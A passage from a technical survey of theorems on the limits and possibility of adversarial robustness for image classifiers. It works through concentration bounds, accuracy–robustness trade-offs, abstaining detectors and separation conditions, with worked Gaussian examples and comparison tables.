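To get from the inequality to adversarial examples, let B be the part of the class that the classifier mislabels, with probability p, and let R be the part that is further than ε from any mislabelled input, with probability q. So q is the robust accuracy on this class. Restricting a distribution to a set of probability p gives a relative entropy of exactly ln(1/p). The condition therefore puts B within σ√(2 ln(1/p)) of the whole class, and R within σ√(2 ln(1/q)). Moving probability from B to R by way of the whole class can't cost more than the two distances together, yet every point of R is more than ε from B. So

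ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/p)) + σ√(2 ln(1/q)).

The first term on the right is the critical perturbation. Once ε exceeds it, q must fall at least as fast as a Gaussian tail. At twice the critical perturbation, the robust accuracy is no higher than the original error rate.

Dohmatob's main examples of distributions that the theorem covers are log-concave densities, whose logarithm curves downwards, and uniform distributions on closed surfaces that have positive curvature in a suitable sense, such as spheres. For densities, the theorem requires the logarithm to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, which excludes log-concave densities with heavier tails, such as exp(−|x|). On a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, σ is about r/√n, so the theorem reproduces the result for the concentric spheres with a worse constant.

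A class that splits into two clusters with an empty gap between them fails the condition for every σ, because moving a little probability from one cluster to the other means carrying it across the gap. For example, if sevens with and without a crossbar formed two such clusters, the theorem would not cover the class "seven".

### A worked Gaussian example

Suppose two classes are Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour picture, with standard deviation σ in every direction and centres 4.65σ apart. The best classifier has a flat boundary halfway between the centres, 2.33σ from each, and misclassifies 1% of inputs.

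For Gaussians, the isoperimetric inequality gives the exact trade-off. If the clean error on a class is p, then

robust error ≥ Φ(ε/σ − Φ⁻¹(1 − p)),

and a flat boundary achieves equality. So with 1% clean error the robust error is 3.4% at a budget of 0.5σ, 9% at σ, 50% at 2.33σ and 99% at 4.65σ. Dohmatob's more general theorem only starts to have an effect at 3.03σ, and guarantees 99% robust error at 6.07σ.

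A typical input is about σ√3072, or 55σ, from the centre of its class, so a change of 2.33σ is only about 4% of that distance. The dimension matters in this example only because it increases the typical distance from the centre. If the class varied in just 25 directions and hardly at all in the others, a typical input would be 5σ from the centre, and the same 2.33σ would be almost half of that. So even when data have thousands of coordinates, the change an attacker needs can be large relative to a typical input's distance from the centre.

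These figures are for the ℓ2 norm. Dohmatob states a much stronger corollary for the ℓ∞ norm, with a critical perturbation smaller by a further factor of √n, but its proof uses an inequality between the norms in the wrong direction. A counterexample is a classifier that errs on a Gaussian class only when the first coordinate is more than 2.33σ above its average. Changing the other 3,071 coordinates doesn't help the attacker. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11σ, the corollary would put the robust accuracy at 1% or less, but it is actually 98.7%. Prescott and colleagues prove the correct version, which gives the same bound in ℓ∞ as in ℓ2 for a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions.

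Dohmatob also reports that the robust accuracy of a network trained on MNIST collapsed under ℓ∞ attacks in roughly the predicted pattern. But this was one undefended network, and the theorem applies to every classifier.

### How slowly the bounds weaken

Neither the bound for the spheres nor any of these results constrains a classifier whose clean error is exactly zero. At zero error, κ(0, ε) is zero and Dohmatob's critical perturbation is infinite. The paper's closing summary says the theorem covers any classifier with "even a bit of accuracy", but the theorem requires a nonzero clean error.

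Lowering the error helps very little as long as it stays above zero. The table gives the perturbation budget at which the robust error must reach one half on the Boolean cube (using a normal approximation) and for a Gaussian class. It also lists Dohmatob's critical perturbation for comparison.

| Clean error | Boolean cube, n = 784 | Gaussian class (ℓ2) | Dohmatob's critical perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
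| 1% | 33 flips | 2.33σ | 3.03σ |
| 0.01% | 52 flips | 3.72σ | 4.29σ |
| 1 in a million | 67 flips | 4.75σ | 5.26σ |
| 1 in 100 million | 79 flips | 5.61σ | 6.07σ |

From top to bottom, the error falls by a factor of a million, while the first two budgets grow by a factor of 2.4. Both budgets are roughly proportional to √(ln(1/p)), where p is the error, as on the spheres. In Dohmatob's formula, doubling the critical perturbation requires raising the error to the fourth power, so an error of 1% would have to fall to 1 in 100 million.

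Mahloujifar and colleagues show that this holds in any normal Lévy family. An attacker whose budget is a vanishing fraction of the typical distance still drives the robust error towards 1, unless the clean error shrinks exponentially with n. Standard learning theory usually guarantees only that error falls like one over a polynomial, which is far too slow.

So better generalisation is a way out in principle, but it takes a lot of training data. If ten times more data halved the error, reducing it from 1% to 1 in a million would take 13 tenfold increases and would only about double the perturbation budget.

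How much this matters depends on the budget a defence has to withstand. In the Gaussian example, a classifier with 1% clean error could still be 96.6% robust at a budget of 0.5σ. In the slides for a conference talk, *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2019) describes the theorem as "not incompatible" with work on defences, because it limits how much robustness anyone can guarantee. That is a fairer reading than the joke on an earlier slide that adversarial examples are "here to stay".

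As on the spheres, a classifier with zero clean error can still be fooled if the attacker can move inputs outside the data distribution, and more samples may not help. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) describes bit strings whose first two bits always agree. The true label is one of those two bits, but no sample shows which. A classifier that reads the first bit never errs on such data, but if the label is the second bit, an attacker can make the classifier wrong on any input by flipping one bit.

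### Is zero error a reasonable target?

Whether zero error is a coherent goal depends on why the labels are unreliable. Sometimes a correct label exists, but an annotator recorded the wrong one. Zero error is then a coherent goal, but the test set can't confirm that a classifier has reached it. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 99%, and one that scores 100% has matched every wrong label.

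Other inputs have no single right answer. Suppose that seven in ten people read a smudged digit as a 4 and the rest read it as a 9. If we treat the label as random, any fixed answer is wrong at least 30% of the time, so no classifier can have zero error. Prescott and colleagues note that the error-region definition doesn't apply in this case, because it needs one true label for every input. Dohmatob's theorem does apply, because it defines an error as an answer that differs from the class the input was drawn from, and two classes can overlap. When they do, every classifier makes errors on at least one of them. For example, the best classifier for the two Gaussians errs on 1% of inputs, and more data can't improve it. When labels are random and the classes meet Dohmatob's condition, the theorem therefore covers every classifier, because none has zero error.

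One could instead count errors only on clear inputs, and either accept both answers for ambiguous inputs or let the classifier answer "I don't know". That makes zero error possible again, and for photographs it seems closer to what people want from a classifier. But if ambiguous inputs made up 1% of photographs, and photographs were as concentrated as the theorems require, most clear photographs would be a small change away from an ambiguous one.

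This doesn't seem to be true of the budgets that researchers usually study. Changing each pixel in a clear photograph of an ox by a few steps out of 255 doesn't normally leave people unsure what it shows. That is some evidence against strong concentration at those budgets, and unlike the argument from the accuracy of human vision, it doesn't depend on human judges making errors. It isn't conclusive, because nobody has searched all the small changes for those that would confuse a person most. Diochnos and colleagues mention work on altered images that may fool people who have little time to decide, and think "I do not know" would be a plausible answer to some of them.

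## Theorems that apply even to perfect classifiers

The theorems for imperfect classifiers all start from the error set, so they can't constrain a classifier that makes no errors. Shafahi and colleagues instead expand the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to any class other than the one under attack. At most one class can take up more than half of the space, so for every other class this set covers at least half of the space, however accurate the classifier is.

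### The proof on the sphere

Suppose that all the images lie on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Some images in the class "ox" may be more likely than others, but the class's probability density is nowhere more than V times what it would be if oxen were spread evenly over the whole sphere. V is 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole sphere, and 10 if they are spread evenly over a tenth of it. Take any classifier that labels at most half of the sphere "ox".

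1. The points with other labels cover at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of those points is at least as large as the ε-expansion of a half-sphere. It therefore misses at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the surface.
3. An ox is safe only if the classifier labels it "ox" and every point within ε of it has that label too. Safe oxen must therefore lie in the part that the expansion misses.
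4. A part with a share δ of the surface contains at most a share Vδ of the oxen.

So, for this class,

robust error ≥ 1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

With n = 3,072, V = 10 and ε = 0.1, only about one ox in a million can be safe. This result uses the corrupted-instance definition of robust error, under which an attack succeeds if the new label differs from the class the input came from.

The result doesn't contradict the 1.15 rule for the two concentric spheres. The theorem applies only when points on the same sphere have at least two different labels. The 1.15 rule gives every point of the inner sphere the same label, so step 1 fails.

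### The density ceiling on the cube

A picture with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. For this case, Shafahi and colleagues describe each class by its density ceiling U_c, the highest value its probability density reaches in the cube. If a class is spread evenly over a region, U_c is one divided by the region's volume, so a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U_c = 1.

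Nobody knows which sets expand least in the cube, so the proof borrows the answer for Gaussian data. Applying the function Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector gives a point spread evenly over the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), so this shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. An expansion by 2.5ε among the Gaussian vectors therefore ends up inside an expansion by ε in the cube. The rest of the argument is the same as on the sphere, and for the ℓ2 norm it gives

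robust error ≥ 1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The original theorem has 2π in the exponent instead of π, which makes the bound look much stronger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this is a misprint, and that the proof in the appendix supports only the weaker bound with π.

The dimension n doesn't appear in the formula. If U_c is 1, a budget of ε = 1 gives a robust error above 99%, although two random points in a cube of 3,072 dimensions are about 22.6 apart. But U_c can depend strongly on n. If a class is spread evenly over a box with sides of length s, the box has volume sⁿ and U_c = 1/sⁿ, which is enormous for large n even if s is only slightly below 1.

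The table shows how little narrowing the theorem allows at n = 3,072. The second column gives the budget as a typical change per colour value.

| ℓ2 budget ε | Typical change, in steps of 255 | Highest U_c before the bound is empty | Shortest side of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 0.9994 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 145 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 14 | 4 × 10¹³ | 0.990 |
| 10 | 46 | 2 × 10¹³⁸ | 0.902 |

The cut-off is abrupt. At ε = 10, a class in a box with sides of 0.91 has a robust error within a trillionth of 100%, but if the sides are 0.90, the theorem guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues also use ε = 10 to illustrate their result on larger photographs. For a picture with 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, this is only about 7 steps per value, but the theorem then gives a guarantee only if the sides of the box are longer than 0.998.

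Two classes in boxes like these would overlap almost completely. If two equal cubes inside the unit cube don't overlap, their sides can be at most 0.5. With sides that short and n = 3,072, the bound guarantees nothing for any ε below 26, which is more than the distance between two random points.

The theorem gives a stronger bound for classes that are narrow in only a few directions. Halving the range of a class in one direction doubles U_c. The bound stays informative after 459 such halvings at ε = 10, but after only two at ε = 0.5. Photographs are narrow in far more directions than that, since each pixel largely determines its neighbours. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volumes of real image classes and found that the bound fell below zero, which makes it uninformative. This doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists, but classes with so little volume do leave room for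 one.

If the images lie on a surface with no volume, U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class some volume, and then attacking the noisy images. But in most directions the class is then only as wide as the noise. If the class were a single image, the noise would have to span 90% of each pixel's range for the theorem to apply at ε = 10.

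### Why the bound is weak for ℓ∞

The cube theorem gives the same formula for ℓ∞ attacks as for ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ2 budget of 10 can still mean a small change to a large image, but an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the image completely, and common ℓ∞ budgets are far smaller than 1. At ε = 8/255, exp(−πε²)/(2πε) is about 5, so the bound is vacuous even for a class spread over the whole cube.

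Shafahi and colleagues also give a tighter version that uses the share of the cube that the classifier assigns to the class. If two classes each fill half of the cube and the classifier is perfect, this version guarantees a robust error of only 6.3% at 8/255. No theorem could guarantee much more, because the true class might depend only on whether the first value is above or below 0.5. The attacker can move that value by at most 0.031, so the attack would work on 6.3% of images.

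The bound gets stronger with more classes. For a class spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube, the lower bound on a perfect classifier's robust error at 8/255 rises to about 23%. This is still far from showing that defences must fail, and the class would have to contain one in every thousand possible images, nearly all of which look like static.

Shafahi and colleagues remark that the ℓ∞ guarantee is much stronger on the sphere. Much of the difference comes from scale. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a typical coordinate is about 0.018 in size, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows changes more than five times that large.

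If the attacker may instead change k values by any amount, the theorem guarantees a robust error of at least 1 − 2U_c · exp(−k²/n). For a class that fills half of the cube, changing 136 of 3,072 values is enough to guarantee a robust error of 99%. As with flipping bits, the number of changes needed grows only like √n, but U_c causes the same problem as before.

### Enlarging MNIST

Classifiers for large photographs are easier to fool than classifiers for MNIST, which might be because the photographs have more dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging MNIST, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the dimension by b² and the ℓ2 norm of every image by b, without adding any information.

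They proved that the limits on robustness grow by exactly the same factor, b. If every classifier for the original digits has a robust error of at least p at budget ε, then every classifier for the enlarged digits has a robust error of at least p at budget bε, and vice versa. The proof converts classifiers for one image size into classifiers for the other.

- Given a classifier for large images, one can classify a small image by enlarging it first. A perturbation of size ε becomes one of size bε. By assumption the attacker can fool the combined system with probability at least p, and this is possible only by fooling the large classifier.
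- Given a classifier for small images, one can classify a large image by averaging each block first. Averaging turns a perturbation of size bε into one of size ε or less, so any attack on the combined system is also an attack on the small classifier.

So more pixels don't make the best possible classifier any easier to fool, relative to the size of the images. Ordinarily trained networks, however, were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits than on the originals. With adversarial training, the size of the perturbation needed to reach a given robust error roughly doubled from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels, and doubled again at 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers.

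Shafahi and colleagues took this as a sign that the adversarially trained networks were close to the fundamental limit. The doubling is weaker evidence than they suggest, because networks that fell short of the limit by the same proportion at every size would also show it. They also attributed the result to U_c growing just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. Strictly, U_c is infinite for the enlarged digits, because the pixels in each block are always identical and so the set of images has zero volume. This doesn't affect the proof about resizing, which doesn't use U_c.

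Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST at 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes (3,072 dimensions). CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Since the dimensions are almost equal, something else about the data or the task must explain the difference. They suggest that complex images are more spread out and so have a lower U_c. This is plausible, but they did not measure U_c for either dataset.

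They call the question in their title ill-posed partly because of this dependence on the data. They add that nobody can know the exact properties of real image distributions, though they suspect that the limits for complex images are "far worse than our intuition tells us". The experiments somewhat support that suspicion, but the cube theorem provides very little support, because at realistic budgets it applies only to classes that fill a large part of the cube.

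### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi and colleagues avoid the problem of volume by assuming that images come from a smooth generator. The generator g turns a latent vector, which is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, into an image. It is smooth if nearby latent vectors give similar images. In the simplest version, two latent vectors at distance t give images at most Lt apart, for some constant L.

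Any classifier of the images also divides up the latent vectors, according to the label that each one's image receives. If no class has more than half of the probability, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality puts most latent vectors a short distance from one with a different label. Smoothness turns this short distance between latent vectors into a short distance between images. The share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of size at most η is therefore at least

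1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L this is 83%. A latent vector is typically √d long, so if images are about as long as their latent vectors, a change of 2L is small relative to the image whenever L is much smaller than √d.

The bound is worse for the defender when there are more classes. A more exact version gives 68% at η = L for two equally likely classes, 89% for ten and 98% for a thousand. The bound is exact when the generator stretches all distances equally and the classifier's boundary is flat in the latent space, so no general argument could improve on it.

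The altered image in this theorem is an output of the generator. Fawzi and colleagues show that allowing other changes lowers the limit by at most half. One can modify any classifier to first replace its input with the nearest image the generator can produce. If fooling the original classifier with generated images takes a change of size r, then by the triangle inequality, fooling the modified version takes a change of at least r/2, whether or not the altered image is one the generator can produce.

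The strong assumption is that the generator is smooth. A continuous generator can't jump from oxen to traffic lights, so it must also produce images in between. The full theorem allows jumps, but then it only covers perturbations larger than the jump. Fawzi and colleagues note that a generator with a separate function for each class may not count as smooth.

They trained DCGAN, an early neural image generator, with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They estimated how smooth each generator was and compared the resulting limits with the robustness of real networks. The table gives the size of change, as a share of a typical image's norm, that is enough to alter the label of a quarter of the images.

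| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for any classifier | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Best network, changes within the generator's output | 0.033 | 0.0083 |
| Best network, any change | 0.014 | 0.0020 |

On CIFAR-10, the limit is 50 times what the best network achieved, even with adversarial training. For an image whose values are all 0.5, a tenth of the norm would be about 13/255 per value. These figures therefore leave a lot of room for better defences. Fawzi and colleagues think the limit is probably too high, because their measure of smoothness is conservative.

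They also proved a version for photographs that the generator only approximates. If the generated images must be moved an average distance of δ to match the real ones, the upper limit on the average distance to an adversarial example rises by δ. The result can therefore cover changes of 1% of an image's norm only if the generated images are, on average, at least that close to real photographs.

### A distribution where accuracy and robustness conflict

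Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution where the most accurate classifiers are the least robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features are each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If η is 3/√d, each of these features is almost useless alone, but their average has the same sign as y 99.9% of the time.

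An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift every weak feature from a mean of ηy to a mean of −ηy. The weak features then look exactly as if they came from the other class. With d = 3,072, the shift is only 0.11 per feature, while each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1. The first feature is ±1, so a small shift can't change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for any classifier,

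robust accuracy ≤ (p/(1 − p)) × clean error.

With p = 95%, the factor is 19. A classifier with 1% clean error therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 0.1% clean error has at most 1.9%. To see why, let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is right, and e₂ its error rate on those whose first feature is wrong.

1. The clean error is p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂.
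2. An attacked input whose first feature is right looks just like a clean input from the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier gives the original label only if it would have been wrong about that clean input, which has probability e₂.
3. In the same way, when the first feature is wrong, the classifier gives the original label with probability e₁.
4. The robust accuracy is therefore at most p·e₂ + (1 − p)·e₁. Since p is at least one half, this is no more than p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

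Here, lowering the clean error towards zero forces the robust accuracy towards zero, even with unlimited training data. This is almost the reverse of the result for the concentric spheres, where robustness required low clean error.

But a defence can work on this distribution, though it lowers clean accuracy by a few points. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy at any budget below 1. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that adversarial training finds this solution for a simple linear classifier, whereas ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy.

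The argument applies only if the weak features are informative when combined, a small change can reverse them, and the robust feature is imperfect. If p were 1, the robust feature alone would give a perfect and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues argue that photographs contain patterns like the weak features, which networks use and people ignore. They found a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 raised robust accuracy from 0% to 42% and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 80%. Those figures fit the theory, but they could also reflect the limits of the training method.

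### When the true class changes too

A theorem that applies to every classifier also applies to one that is correct at every point in the space. That classifier's output changes only where the true class changes, so the theorem can hold only if most inputs are within the perturbation budget of an input from another class.

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) treat all possible images of a given size as equally likely, so they need no assumption about photographs. They prove that for every classifier, and for every class with at most half of the images, changing a small number of values in an image can change its label, for almost every image in the class. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing 634 of the 150,528 values is enough for 99% of the class.

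Dai and Gifford show that the bound is close to the best possible by using a classifier that adds up all the values in an image and checks whether the total is more than half of the maximum. If the task is to tell bright images from dark ones, this classifier is perfect. In 3,072 dimensions, the total for a random image has a standard deviation of 16. Raising or lowering every value by 16/3072, or 1.3 steps on a 255-step scale, therefore changes the answer for about 68% of images. The corrupted-instance definition counts all of these as successful attacks, but a defence has no errors to fix, because the images really have changed from dark to bright or the reverse and the classifier's new answers are correct.

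Dai and Gifford argue that their bound must also apply to people. They imagine someone who looks at images on a screen and labels those that show something recognisable. Most possible images look like static, so the labelled ones make up less than half of the total. Changing a small number of values would turn most of the labelled images into ones that the person labels differently or not at all. They accept that people may see such changes clearly.

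This alarming conclusion about human vision depends on counting all possible images equally. There are presumably far more possible pictures of an ox barely recognisable through static than clean photographs of oxen. Most images in the class "ox" would then be borderline cases, and the bound could hold for them without holding for any photograph anyone has taken.

In the adversarial examples that worry people, by contrast, the image still shows the original object, as when a network calls a photograph of an ox a traffic light because of a faint added pattern. By the earlier argument from human vision, a theorem about all classifiers can't hold for photographs that people still recognise after every change within the budget, so such a theorem can't explain why networks misclassify them.

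Tsipras and colleagues' distribution has no fixed true label for each input, but something similar happens. After the attack, an input is usually more likely to have come from the opposite class, so an accurate classifier that changes its answer is making the best guess from the data. The new answer counts as a mistake only if the original label still applies, as it would for a person who ignored the weak features.

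### Answering "don't know"

All these theorems are about classifiers that assign a class to every input. Shafahi and colleagues concede that a classifier that can answer "don't know" could escape their guarantees, since it could assign classes only in a very small part of the cube. They add that an attacker could still do damage by pushing images into the "don't know" region. This might be tolerable for a content filter that passes doubtful images to a human reviewer, but it is a bigger problem for a self-driving car that can't tell what is in front of it.

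Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove that abstaining can protect against any test inputs, not just slightly perturbed ones. Their learner trains a classifier on labelled examples. An attacker who knows everything about that classifier then chooses a batch of test inputs. Before answering, the learner sees the whole batch without labels and decides which inputs to reject.

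The learner needs the batch because an attacker who finds a single error can submit it thousands of times. A dense cluster of copies is suspicious, even though one copy may look normal. The algorithm searches for an alternative classifier that agrees with the original on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

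Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that the learner makes few errors on the test inputs and would reject few inputs from the training distribution. With n training examples and n test inputs, both rates are at most about √(D/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. If D were a million, n would have to be around 100 million to guarantee rates of at most 10%. The guarantee also requires one of the available classifiers to be entirely correct, although a weaker version allows for some error.

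They can't guarantee that the learner answers many of the test inputs. The further the test inputs are from the training distribution, the more it may have to reject, and it may reject everything if the two have nothing in common. An attacker who perturbs every image could therefore stop the system from answering at all, much as Shafahi and colleagues warned. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), which develops the same approach, acknowledges that its algorithms are not robust to small perturbations but may at least abstain on perturbed inputs.

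A more demanding goal is to answer correctly on clean inputs and to either answer correctly or reject on inputs perturbed within the budget. This is what researchers usually want from a detector of adversarial examples. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector that achieves this at budget ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier that is equally robust at ε/2.

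The new classifier uses the detector's label whenever the detector gives one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier looks for any point within ε/2 that the detector accepts, and uses that point's label. Suppose an attacker has moved a clean input x by at most ε/2. The search always finds a point, because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any point it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, and the detector never accepts a point that close to x with a wrong label, so the classifier's answer is correct.

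The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues shows where the factor of two comes from. When η is 6/√d, a classifier that uses only the sign of the weak features' average withstands shifts of up to η/2 on the 99.87% of inputs whose average starts out more than η/2 on the correct side of zero. A detector that rejects every input whose average is within η/2 of zero withstands shifts of up to η on the same inputs.

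An impossibility theorem that covers every classifier at budget ε therefore also covers every detector at budget 2ε. Tramèr gives the detector's budget as ε/2, but that doesn't follow from the theorem, and the detector just described is a counterexample. With the correct factor, Shafahi and colleagues concede fairly little. Where the density ceiling is low enough for their theorem to apply, a detector that must still answer on clean images can at most double the budget it withstands.

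Tramèr used the reduction to check published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, and other researchers later broke many of those detectors.

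Tramèr's title includes "nearly" because the new classifier may be impractically slow. It has to find an accepted point near each rejected one, which is intractable when the detector is a neural network. Limits that come from the data still apply to detection, because the new classifier needs no more training examples than the detector did. The reduction doesn't extend limits on computation to detection, so detection could still be easier in practice.

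## When a robust classifier must exist

If an impossibility bound is vacuous, a robust classifier may exist, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. Positive theorems prove that one exists by assuming the data has a certain property and constructing a classifier that withstands attack.

### From robustness to small volume

Pal and colleagues first prove a result in the other direction, from robustness to geometry. Suppose that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and that no ℓ2 change within the budget ε can push an input out of the ball. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ, then at least one class is localised. That is, some region S contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and

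Vol(S) ≤ C · exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of the set of points that the classifier assigns to the class. The proof shrinks this set.

1. Robust error is an average over the classes, so at least one class, say "ox", has a robust error of at most δ. Let A be the set of points that the classifier labels "ox".
2. An ox is safe only if every point within ε of it is also in A. Let S be the set of all points with this property, which is A shrunk by ε. S contains at least 1 − δ of the oxen.
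3. Adding a margin of ε to S gives a set that still fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the margin raises the nth root of the volume by at least ε times the nth root of the unit ball's volume.
4. The unit ball is at least as large as A. So the nth root of Vol(S) is at most 1 − ε times the nth root of Vol(A), and Vol(S) is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ · Vol(A), which is below exp(−nε) · Vol(A).

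With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, S has less than a ten-trillionth of the volume of A.

Pal and colleagues infer from this and the robustness of human vision that photographs are localised. The theorem supports that inference less than it seems to, because the assumption about the edge of the ball already implies most of the conclusion. If no change of size ε can push an input out of the ball, the input is within 1 − ε of the centre, and a ball of that radius has only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the full ball's volume. So all such data are localised relative to the full ball, whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem adds much only when A is a small part of the ball.

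In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) extend the theory to attacks that change at most k of an image's n values by any amount. They work on the cube and drop the assumption about the edge, since changing one value is enough to reach the edge. The volume bound becomes C · exp(−k²/n), with C now at least 1. They apply this to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because people can still recognise a photograph after a few pixels change. But for a photograph with 150,528 values, the bound for robustness to ten changed values is at least 99.9% of the cube, which excludes almost nothing. k must be above 800 before the bound can fall to 1%.

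Photographs are almost certainly localised, because a picture chosen at random from all possible pictures practically never looks like a photograph. The 2024 paper also gives this simpler reason.

### Labelling the space around each class

Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists. If someone labels photographs by coin toss, both classes occupy the same tiny region, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Even if the classes don't overlap, they may lie on two thin sheets a thousandth of a unit apart. An accurate classifier then exists, but an attacker can easily push inputs from one sheet to the other.

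Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. For each class, they choose a region that contains all but a share δ of the class, and they require that at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of any other class's region. Under this condition, some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ.

To construct the classifier, label every point within ε of the ox region "ox", unless it is also within ε of another class's region. Do the same for the other classes, and label the remaining points in any way. Take an ox that lies in the ox region and is more than 2ε from every other class's region. After a change of at most ε, it is still within ε of the ox region and more than ε from the other regions, so the classifier still labels it "ox". The classifier can fail only on the share δ outside the region and the share γ near other regions. The 2024 paper points out that the same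 argument works for any way of measuring distance, including the number of changed pixels.

The proof does not depend on the regions' volume. Suppose one class fills the part of the cube where the first value is below 0.3, and another fills the part where it is above 0.7. Together they fill 60% of the cube, yet a threshold at 0.5 on the first value still classifies both correctly after any ℓ2 or ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.2. Robustness to larger changes does require small volumes. By Shafahi and colleagues' argument for the cube, if a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class and withstands ℓ2 changes of 3 at every point in that class, the class fills at most about 3 parts in 10¹⁴ of the cube.

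### A small class on a sphere

Pal and colleagues construct an example to show how localised data escape the impossibility theorems. It has two equally common classes on a sphere of radius 1, with distance measured along the surface. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 at distance θ from P is proportional to 1/sinⁿ⁻²(θ), which grows without limit close to P. The ring of points at distance θ has a size proportional to sinⁿ⁻²(θ), so the two factors cancel and every distance between 0 and 0.1 is equally likely.

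The density is unbounded, so the density ratio V in Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the sphere is infinite, which makes the bound vacuous.

Pal and colleagues' classifier cuts the sphere with a flat plane and labels everything within 0.1 of P as class 1. An attacker with a budget ε of up to 0.1 can move a class 1 input across the cut if the input is more than 0.1 − ε from P, and a fraction ε/0.1 of the class is that far away. Class 2 is almost unaffected, because hardly any of the sphere is near P in high dimensions. The overall robust error is therefore about 5ε, which is 5% at a budget of 0.01 and 50% at 0.1, where the attacker can move all of class 1 across the cut.

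This isn't very robust, but moving the cut away from P helps a lot. In 100 dimensions, which Pal and colleagues use for their plots, a classifier can label everything within 0.7 of P as class 1. No attack with a budget of up to 0.6 can then fool it on a class 1 input. At a budget of 0.6, an attacker can fool it only on class 2 inputs within 1.3 of P. These make up less than 0.5% of class 2, so the overall robust error is below 0.25%.

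The unbounded density matters little. If class 1 were spread evenly over its small cap, V would still be above 10¹⁰⁰, and the bound would be vacuous for every budget below 2, which is more than a quarter of the way around the sphere. The classifier with the wider cut would be just as robust, because its robustness comes from the nearly empty space around class 1.

### Separated classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter condition. It calls a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. A simple rule that assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member is then perfect.

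If an image of an ox is changed by less than r, the altered image is less than r from the original and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every member of every other class. The rule therefore still labels it "ox", so the rule's clean error and robust error are both zero at every budget below r. Accuracy and robustness do not conflict on such data. Tsipras and colleagues proved a conflict for a distribution that is not separated, because its weak features are normally distributed and can take any value in either class.

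Yang and colleagues then measured the gaps between classes in four image datasets by finding the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine larger ones.

| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Gap needed (twice the budget) | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap from test to training set |
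|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

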